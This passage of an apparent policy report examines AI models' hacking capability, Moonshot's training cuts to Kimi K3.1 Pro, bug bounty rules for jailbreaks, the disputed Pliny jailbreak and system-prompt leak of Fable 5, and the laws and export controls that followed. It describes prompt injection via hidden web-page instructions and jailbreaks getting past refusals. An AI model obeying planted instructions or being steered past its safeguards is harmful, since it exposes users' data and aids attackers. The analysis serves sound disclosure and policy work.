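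For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to remove some of the skill itself. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting flaws as its training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, where the model learns by trial and error. It removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding work.

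Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an exploit that would let an attacker run any code. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores, all from Moonshot's own tests.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
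|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still far better at writing exploits than K3. Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by about 57 points, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain.

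This result partly supports Moussouris. A model with broad coding skill could still write most of the exploits after Moonshot removed the security material, which suggests that much of the ability comes from understanding software in general. But the filtering may have missed some material, and more thorough filtering might remove more of the skill.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a weaker commitment than promising a harmless model. According to Maier, the company says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This argument about uplift depends on attackers being able to get useful help from those closed models. But the closed models' safeguards may stop many attackers, who could then use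 K3.1 Pro with no developer watching. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could also try to train the missing material back in.

K3.1 Pro looks weaker at hacking in an independent test than in Moonshot's own. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports results on 100 exercises in attacking websites and similar services without seeing their source code. K3.1 Pro solved 12, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21, and the leader, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. The cuts may have done more damage on this kind of work, but K3.1 Pro could also be weaker at it for other reasons.

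Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, especially organizations with old software that nobody else inspects. Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside tester, measures this defensive ability with its Cyber Index, which scores how well AI agents find and fix vulnerabilities. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi's score on the index rose from 41% for K3 to 64% for K3.1 Pro. On CyberGym-E2E-AA, another Artificial Analysis test, the score rose from 58% to 95%. That test appears to be a version of a benchmark in which an agent has to find a flaw, demonstrate it and patch it, so it covers most of Moussouris's loop.

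Even with the cuts, K3.1 Pro is clearly much better at defense than K3. The cuts may still have made it less useful to defenders, because it also had far more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and the gains from that training could hide a loss. Without the cuts, the model might have scored 65% on the Cyber Index, or 80%. Moonshot has both versions and could compare them, but it does not appear to have published a defensive score for the unfiltered one. If the unfiltered version is no better at finding and fixing flaws than the released one, Moonshot has found a way to weaken attackers without hurting defenders, but if it is much better, Moussouris was right about the harm to defenders.

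## What bug bounties pay for, and disputed reports

A company that runs a bug bounty has to decide which findings count, because it pays for some reports and rejects others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all run bounties, and the main program at each company excludes jailbreaks. A rejected jailbreak report may mean that the company thinks its model behaved acceptably, or only that it handles jailbreaks through another channel.

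### How ordinary software bounties work

An ordinary bug bounty lists the targets it covers. Google's main program, which has run since November 2010, names web domains such as google.com and youtube.com. The researcher must also describe the flaw well enough for the company to reproduce and fix it. Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program*, which covers the Firefox browser, does not require a full exploit, but it pays nothing if engineers cannot identify or fix the problem from the report.

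A company can reject even a reproducible report on the grounds that the product works as intended. In an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, Katie Moussouris called Amazon's finding about Fable 5 "the model working as intended".

Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Under the rules of its general bounty, Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability, because it holds the user who turned on the mode responsible. A researcher could object that someone who accepts edits has not agreed to run whatever Claude writes, especially if instructions hidden in a project led Claude to write something malicious. Anthropic's position is fair only if users understand that risk when they turn the mode on. The company does accept reports of Claude Code running commands by bypassing the permission prompt.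 Unwanted code can run on the user's computer in both cases, but Anthropic distinguishes them by what the user agreed to.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offer a more useful way to handle features that people can abuse. They give the example of a social network that lets people import their contacts to see which friends have joined. Google considers this a feature, but without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use it to build a huge database of users. The flaw is the missing limit, so the fix is to add one and keep the feature. By the same reasoning, a model that reviews code for security flaws may be working as intended, but a lack of controls on someone who runs thousands of reviews against other people's software could still be a failure.

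The usual bounty rules fit model outputs badly. The same prompt can work once and fail the next time, and the developer may have changed the model or its classifiers before anyone reads the report. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, but people can word a jailbreak in thousands of ways, and blocking one wording may leave the others. Jailbreaks are also hard to count. Anthropic pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, but it may be unclear whether two jailbreaks share a cause.

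A jailbreak test also usually has no victim. A typical software flaw lets an attacker read or change another user's data, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets the answer in their own session. Any harm comes later, usually to someone who does not use the product.

### OpenAI's exclusions

OpenAI's first public bug bounty, in 2023, excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses. OpenAI (2025) kept that exclusion in its policy on CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, which identify software flaws in a public catalog so that people can look them up and check whether they have the patch. OpenAI can assign these numbers to flaws in its own products, but not to jailbreaks, hallucinations or policy bypasses, although it calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities". Most jailbreaks would be ineligible anyway, because OpenAI generally reserves the numbers for flaws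 in software that it distributes, and ChatGPT's models run on the company's own servers.

In March 2026, OpenAI announced a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays for some problems that are not ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It largely covers AI agents. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page so that another person's agent reads them and leaks that person's data. To qualify, the attack has to work at least half the time.

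That threshold is reasonable when an attacker may get only one chance at each victim. It would make little sense for jailbreaks, because the user can try again. OpenAI avoids the problem by excluding jailbreaks from the program.

It also excludes policy bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as getting a model to use rude language or to give information that is easy to find with a search engine. The second example is a test of uplift, though OpenAI does not use the word. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they give a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* also quotes a rule that OpenAI "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". A report that a model should refuse more often would probably count as such a request.

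If Amazon's researchers had found the same weakness in an OpenAI model, this program would probably have rejected their report, because the test, as Moussouris described it, put no user's data at risk.

### Fixing the challenge in advance

OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks in biology, and it defines the winning result in advance. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry safety questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts.

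In July 2026, OpenAI turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private program and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and those the company accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement. Reports of software flaws can earn far more. Pogorelec (2026) reports that OpenAI's bug bounty now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional critical finding.

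A predefined challenge removes most of the disagreement about what counts. OpenAI has already decided that the questions matter, so the winner does not have to prove the answers are dangerous, and the company cannot later dismiss them as harmless. The number of questions also defines "universal." Anthropic did the same in 2024, when it offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of a safeguard system it had not yet released. According to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a jailbreak would qualify if it got the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions.

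Disputes are still possible. Someone has to judge whether each answer is right, and OpenAI has discretion over whether to pay for partial success, so a tester who gets nine of ten answers may earn nothing. The developer also writes the questions and could leave out subjects where its safeguards are weak. The NDA for the 2025 contest covered every prompt, answer and finding, so the public could not see how OpenAI judged the entries.

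A developer could set up a similar challenge for cybersecurity. The developer might put ten programs with undisclosed flaws in a sealed test environment, confirm that no widely available model can exploit them, and pay for a technique that gets the protected model to exploit all ten. Amazon's finding would not have qualified. But the developer would need new programs whenever rival models improved, and would not pay for a narrow technique that revealed only one flaw, even a very dangerous one.

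### Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and 0DIN

The other programs differ in whether they accept jailbreaks at all and in how they rank what they accept.

| Program | Are jailbreaks in scope? | What mainly decides severity or reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general bounty | No, but Anthropic takes reports by email | Whether a working proof of concept affects a core product |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program | Yes, for Fable 5, but unpaid | Probably Anthropic's draft CJS scale |
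| Google's AI bounty | No, but users can report them inside the product | Harm to a victim's account or data, and the importance of the product |
| Microsoft's Copilot bounty | No, but Microsoft reviews some reports separately | Harm to other users, and whether the victim has to click on anything |
| 0DIN | Yes, usually for $500 to $1,000 | The kind of boundary the tester broke, and its impact |

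Google addressed AI help with finding flaws years before the Fable dispute. Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session and any harmful use that was "already possible with other tools". One example was finding a vulnerability in open-source software, which public code-scanning tools could already do. That exclusion was sensible for the models of 2023, but it would be a poor reason to reject a report today if the model had found a flaw that no scanner could detect.

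In October 2025, Google moved AI bug reports into a separate program. The program pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that bonuses could bring the total to $30,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google's view that a bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google still asks people to report jailbreaks, but through its products' feedback tools.

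Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* also pays up to $30,000, and it excludes prompt attacks that affect only the attacker. In its severity guide, Microsoft rates an attack as critical if it steals another user's data without the victim doing anything, and as important if the victim has to click. Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating and decides only whether to investigate it. One of its content categories, "Malicious Uses", covers output that greatly reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to do harm, particularly if the information is not widely available. This criterion is close to the capability gain on Anthropic's scale. Microsoft (2024) wrote earlier that a jailbreak's severity depended on which guardrail it circumvented.

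Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. Someone who traces a Copilot jailbreak to the underlying OpenAI model may therefore get no payment from either company's public bounty.

Mozilla's 0DIN does pay researchers for getting restricted content out of a model, and its *Program Scope* includes Fable 5. The rewards are low, at $500 to $1,000, compared with $15,000 for extracting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Researchers can first send a short summary, and within three business days 0DIN tells them whether the finding is in scope and roughly what it might pay. Like OpenAI's biology challenge, this process settles some disputes early, but it also works for findings that nobody anticipated.

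Anthropic's rules on disclosure differ between its bounty programs. In the general bounty, it supports testers' right to disclose a flaw but asks them to wait for written confirmation, and it lets them report similar flaws to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone can submit to the cyber jailbreak program without an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. The bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks is much stricter, since participants need express consent to disclose even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed.

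Microsoft expects researchers to coordinate publication with it, and OpenAI expects the same for software flaws. 0DIN publishes model flaws itself once it decides that they no longer materially affect mainstream models. If a company responds to a report of a flaw in an application, 0DIN gives it up to 120 days to fix the flaw.

Legal protection is weakest for people who test jailbreaks. A safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Anthropic's general bounty includes one, though Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Microsoft's bounties also include one. Google's abuse rules require testers to attack only their own accounts and obey the law, but include no safe harbor.

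Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that safe harbors may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programs but forbid them in their usage policies. The terms of 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program, contain no safe harbor, and Mozilla could not waive another company's rules anyway. A tester could therefore earn $500 from 0DIN for jailbreaking Claude and then lose their Claude account.

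### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Shortly after Fable 5 launched on June 9, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots as evidence and described a method that used several AI agents. The model's answers reportedly contained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

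Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of Fable's safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, a weakness of nearly all language models. It also said that its strongest protections are classifiers separate from the model, and that getting past a refusal does not disable them. Anthropic concluded that some of the answers in the examples had not come from Fable, and that the others contained only general information from public sources and gave no meaningful uplift. It added that a wider review of recent use found no evidence of anyone bypassing the safeguards to get truly dangerous content.

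Anthropic partly concedes Pliny's point in its reply. Refusal training is also a safeguard, so if Pliny got Fable to stop refusing, that safeguard failed even if every classifier worked. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further, writing in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction meant to keep Fable from creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". His two-sentence post did not address Anthropic's argument that the answers were harmless.

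The company's claim about where some answers came from is plausible, because Pliny could have mistaken an answer from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, for one from Fable. If that happened, the classifier worked as intended.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic should have records of which model answered each request, but the public cannot see them. Pliny could have released complete prompts and answers, but that would have given everyone the technique, and even a full transcript would not prove which model wrote it. Other testers could try to repeat the method only until June 12, when Anthropic switched Fable off. By the time the model returned, the company had added a classifier.

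Judging uplift would also require an expert in each subject who could read the full answers. A government institute with those answers and Anthropic's records could have checked both sides' claims, but no such review seems to be public. Anthropic's own review of usage is useful but not conclusive evidence, because a technique that gets past a company's automated checks may also escape a later search.

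Pliny had little financial reason to report the finding privately. Anthropic's general bounty excluded jailbreaks, and its cyber jailbreak program did not yet exist. The company gave an email address for jailbreak reports, but its rules mentioned no payment for them. 0DIN might have paid up to about $1,000 if the finding was not already public.

Pliny also published what was allegedly Fable's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Companies disagree about whether extracting one is a security finding. 0DIN classes it as a low-severity flaw with a $100 reward, although it marks the category "N/A" for every model on its list. Anthropic does not try to prevent such leaks and publishes its system prompts itself. Microsoft does not consider extraction a vulnerability. One argument for treating it as a flaw is that the instructions may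 contain secrets or help an attacker plan a jailbreak. Google's 2023 rules offered a sensible compromise by counting extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information.

### Proposals for better disclosure

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, one of them about building a chemical weapon, with the details redacted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in AI Frontiers that the only response was automated.

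They also tried Google's feedback tools. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but Google does not acknowledge the report, and the form has no place to explain the technique. This seriously weakens Google's argument that jailbreaks belong in product feedback. Even if a bounty is the wrong format, a developer needs to know how someone got the answer before it can prevent a recurrence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed can help criminals, but they object that NDAs often last long after the fix. An NDA may also leave researchers unsure whether they can legally warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Moussouris, who helped make coordinated disclosure normal for software, asks in the essay why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

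Anthropic's general rules give an email address, and Microsoft's portal accepts reports of harmful AI content, so the essay goes too far in saying that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report the most dangerous jailbreaks directly to developers. Still, an address helps little if nobody answers, as at xAI.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make several changes now. NDAs should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set waiting period has passed. They should also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies. Developers should accept reports all year and publish the rules they use to grade them. A researcher who disagrees with a grade should ideally be able to appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's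 approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

This kind of appeal would suit disputes like Pliny's if the expert could see the full answers and the company's records. It would also make a company less likely to choose a definition of "jailbreak" after seeing the finding.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has taken reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs since 1988. The clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and pay researchers from a developer-supported fund. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the CERT center's existing process. 0DIN already accepts jailbreaks, pays for them and contacts the developer,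 but developers can decline to receive the full report.

Gleave has an interest in these proposals because finding jailbreaks is part of FAR.AI's business, but developers have adopted parts of them. OpenAI's biology bounty now runs continuously, still under an NDA. Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program allows publication, but it offers no payment and covers only Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened that program because of the shutdown in June, since the company keeps much tighter rules for biological and chemical jailbreaks.

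Developers may be most reluctant to have a clearinghouse notify governments at the same time as companies. In June, officials heard about a narrow bypass, and Fable was offline within days. The proposed embargo would keep a finding from the public while the developer repaired the problem, but it would not stop a government from acting before the repair was finished. Officials would be less likely to act that early if they trusted the clearinghouse's grades.

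## What laws and public bodies treat as harmful

In June, officials had no law written for jailbreaks, but lawmakers had been dealing with dual-use hacking tools for decades. The main laws on these tools depend partly on what people intend to do with them.

### Hacking tools and criminal intent

Article 6 of the 2001 Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime, requires member countries to make it a crime to produce, sell, distribute or possess certain hacking tools (Council of Europe, *Convention on Cybercrime*, 2025). A prosecutor has to prove that the tool was designed or adapted "primarily" for offenses such as illegal access, and that the accused intended it to be used for one.

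According to the notes, the drafters debated at length how to treat dual-use tools. They thought a ban on tools designed exclusively for crime would be too narrow, because prosecutors could hardly ever prove their case. They also rejected a ban on all tools, under which guilt would have depended on intent alone. As a compromise, they chose to ban tools designed "primarily" for crime, and they expected this wording to exclude most dual-use tools.

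Article 6 also explicitly protects testers. Under the article, it is not an offense to make or keep a tool for a lawful purpose, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Countries can opt out of most of the article, but they must at least ban the sale and distribution of passwords and access codes for criminal use.

Nobody designs a general AI model primarily for breaking into computers, so selling one would not violate Article 6 even if some customers were criminals. Prosecutors would probably have an easier case against the criminal who was selling a hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models. A jailbreak prompt is harder to classify, because the buyer already has an account with the model's developer and the prompt does not give access to anyone else's computer.

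Britain's law is broader because Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, as given in *Computer misuse offences*, applies to tools regardless of their design. It covers any "article", including any program or data in electronic form, so an exploit written by a model could count. It is a crime to make or supply an article intending someone to use it for computer crime, and the maximum sentence is two years. It is also a crime to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" that way, even if the supplier hopes it won't be.

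Parliament added this section in 2006 and later extended it. Under the original wording, in *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer misuse offences*, obtaining a tool was an offense only if the person planned to supply it to someone. The current version also covers people who intend to use the tool themselves.

Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* contains no exception for security testing, so testers have to rely on the definition of the underlying crime. Under section 1, access is criminal only if it is unauthorized and the person knows that. A tool meant only for tests that the system's owner has approved is therefore not meant for a crime. This protects a hired tester better than a researcher who publishes a tool for anyone to download, because the researcher may well expect some criminals to use it.

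The word "likely" is difficult to apply to a model with millions of users. If 1% of the people who ask for a certain exploit are attackers, any single answer is unlikely to help a criminal. But if the developer answers 1,000 such requests, the chance that at least one answer reaches an attacker is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The developer's legal position could depend on whether a court treated each answer as a separate article or the whole model as one. Treating each answer separately seems more natural for a hosted model, because the customer receives only the answers, whereas a developer that publishes its weights supplies the model itself.

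### The Wassenaar Arrangement and "intrusion software"

Countries have also tried to control exports of security tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries to coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added controls on systems for creating and operating "intrusion software", and on the technical knowledge needed to develop it. The term roughly means software that evades a computer's defenses to take data or change how a program runs. The members were mainly worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

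Security researchers routinely share that kind of knowledge. An American who finds a flaw in a German company's product may send the company an exploit and an explanation of how it works, and a spyware maker could use the same explanation. Read literally, the controls could have required the American to get an export license before warning the company. A team responding to an ongoing attack in several countries could have needed licenses to explain the attacker's methods to colleagues abroad.

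Katie Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the controls. In her Luta Security post, she writes that their broad wording accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defense, and risked "catastrophic delays" for defenders. In 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The United States had proposed its own version in 2015, but security companies objected so strongly that it did not adopt one until 2021.

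The exemptions depend on what the sender is doing, because a spyware maker may want the same technical content. Moussouris argues that the controls on Fable 5 repeated the original mistake by harming defenders while "doing nothing to impede attackers". The Wassenaar history supports her claim about defenders better than her claim about attackers. Waiting for a license clearly hurts people who obey the law, but she offers no evidence of how the 2013 controls affected spyware sales.

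When the US Commerce Department first eased its controls on Anthropic's models, it exempted named organizations instead of defensive activities. A list of names is easier to enforce, but a defender not on it gets no benefit.

### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before Commerce imposed those controls, President Trump signed an order that took a different approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that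 these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

The order does not define a jailbreak or set a rule for what officials should do when someone finds one. Its threshold depends on what a model can do, so a model could be covered even if its safeguards had never failed. The order also treats the same capability as something defenders need, and directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A separate section directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which was already a crime without AI.

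The public can't see where the threshold is. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized the voluntary testing framework, but released neither the document nor the testing metrics. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. That month the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to produce key documents.

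The government may have a precise threshold for dangerous capability, and perhaps even a rule about jailbreaks, but outside researchers cannot apply either to their findings. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them. That reason is much weaker for a general description of which bypasses officials consider serious.

Under the order, CAISI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards, can supply evidence but does not decide what follows from it. *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of Commerce. Commerce consults on the framework, but the NSA director decides which models it covers.

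In July, Kessler, the head of export controls at Commerce, told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's voluntary process, according to S&P Global. He also expected the government to write more rules on model releases.

### NIST's idea of marginal risk

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* is voluntary guidance for developers. CSIS links it to marginal risk, which is essentially another name for uplift.

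CSIS explains the idea with a ladder. A harmful act becomes feasible at a certain height, each attacker starts partway up, and the model adds some rungs. The same rungs might take an expert to that height but leave a novice far below it, so a single threshold can't fit both.

How much a model adds to a risk also depends on which outcome is measured. CSIS cites a biology study in which nonexperts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed work with several stages. Similarly, a model may greatly improve an attacker's ability to find software flaws but raise the chance of a successful break-in much less. NIST's guidance helps developers reason about such differences,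 but it does not set a threshold for government action.

### The legal basis of the June 12 controls

The letter that shut down Fable relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

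Neither test involves a jailbreak. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), about the same letter, reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be true if the letter named a risk without giving the facts behind it.

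A bypass could still be relevant, because a foreign agency with a Fable account would gain more if the model's safeguards were weak. But Lutnick may not have meant safeguards against dangerous answers. Axios reports that the June 26 letter cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" and Lutnick's finding that appropriate safeguards were in place. The letter lifted restrictions on Mythos 5, which has fewer limits on its answers than Fable, so "safeguards" probably referred mostly to control over who could use the model.

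Mayer Brown calls the use of these powers novel. Commerce had sought to control model weights, but not access to a model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that Commerce lacked that power. The military-intelligence rule also applies only to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

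Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that giving a foreigner inside the United States access to technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology to them. Fable's users see the model's answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can train its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation, so access gradually gives the technology away. The essay responds that people can also, with difficulty, work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

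Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The Harvard essay also credits him with another theory, that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. Under that theory, the content of a red-team finding would at least matter, since a dangerous exploit might qualify and a routine repair would not. But the letter restricted whole models and did not mention individual answers.

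Members of Congress also asked, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later testified that private letters to companies need no formal sign-off from other departments. That does not clearly answer the question, because Commerce's letter relied on the act as well as on the military-intelligence rule.

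An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the export controls on June 23. Commerce lifted them a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were legal. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter lifting them, which simply says that a license is "no longer required". Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a control with technical parameters so that every developer would know which capabilities concern the government, but Commerce does not appear to have done so.

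### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how developers can meet these duties, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

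The code lists offensive cyber capability among four risks that signatories must always assess. This risk covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model might enable by automating the discovery of software flaws and the writing of exploits, or by making attacks possible for less skilled people. A developer does not breach the code just because its model is good at finding flaws, but it must assess the risk and explain why it is acceptable. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same skill.

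Under the code, safeguards should withstand jailbreaking, but the code has no severity scale for jailbreaks. A bypass would matter most if it undermined the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The duty to report serious incidents depends on harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so Amazon's tests of Fable would not have triggered it. Under the act as adopted, the European Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026.

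Britain has no comparable law for AI models. Its AI Security Institute tests capabilities and safeguards but has no power to stop a release. CSIS cites the institute's May 2026 finding that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. Officials can see from this how fast the skill is growing, but not at what point it becomes unacceptable.

Ofcom, which regulates online services, defines red teaming in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) as attacking a model with prompts to see whether it can generate "harmful content". The paper is not formal guidance, and its examples are mostly pornography, terrorist material, fraud and child sexual abuse images. The definition judges a model by its output, which works well for abuse images because they are harmful whoever asked for them. According to the paper, British law criminalised possessing these images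 so broadly that companies could not test directly for them without risking prosecution. A report of a software flaw is different because the software's owner may need it urgently. For security work, Ofcom's advice to define the harm clearly before testing is more useful than its definition of red teaming.

### One request under each rule

Suppose a stranger asks a public AI model to examine the software behind a library's booking form. The model finds a flaw already listed in public databases. It doesn't write an exploit, and nobody has yet attacked the library.

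| Rule | What it acts on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | The tool's main purpose and the person's intent | No offense by the developer; probably none by the stranger, since a description of a flaw is not a tool designed for crime |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | What the supplier intends or believes, and what the recipient intends | Probably no offense by the developer; possibly one by a stranger who plans a break-in |
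| Wassenaar controls | Exports of certain software and knowledge | Probably no restriction, since the flaw is public |
| US order of June 2 | The model's capability; separately, crimes committed with AI | No effect on the model's status, and no crime until someone breaks in |
| US controls of June 12 | Foreigners' access to two named models | A violation if the model is Fable 5 and the stranger is an unlicensed foreigner |
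| NIST guidance | Risk added beyond existing tools | Little or none |
| EU code of practice | Risk of large-scale attacks, and safeguards against them | One item of evidence about the model, and no serious incident |
| Ofcom's paper | Harmful content | Unclear, because a flaw report is useful to the library too |

The export controls are the only rule in the table under which the stranger's nationality would decide the outcome. While they were in force, Anthropic would have needed a license to let a Canadian tourist use Fable to plan dinner, but not to let an American burglar use it to study the library's software. This follows from using a law about foreign access to address a weakness that anyone could exploit.

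If the stranger goes on to break into the library, they commit a crime in Britain, the United States and any other country that follows the Budapest Convention. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a model helped.

If the stranger had to jailbreak the model to get the answer, most of the results in the table would stay the same, but the EU code would give the developer a reason to check its safeguards. In Britain, a prosecutor might argue that the jailbreak was unauthorized access because the developer's terms forbid jailbreaking. That would be a broad reading of section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, since the developer had allowed the stranger to use the model and the answer contained nothing private. But section 1 does not require harm, so the same argument could be used against a researcher who jailbroke a model only to report the weakness.
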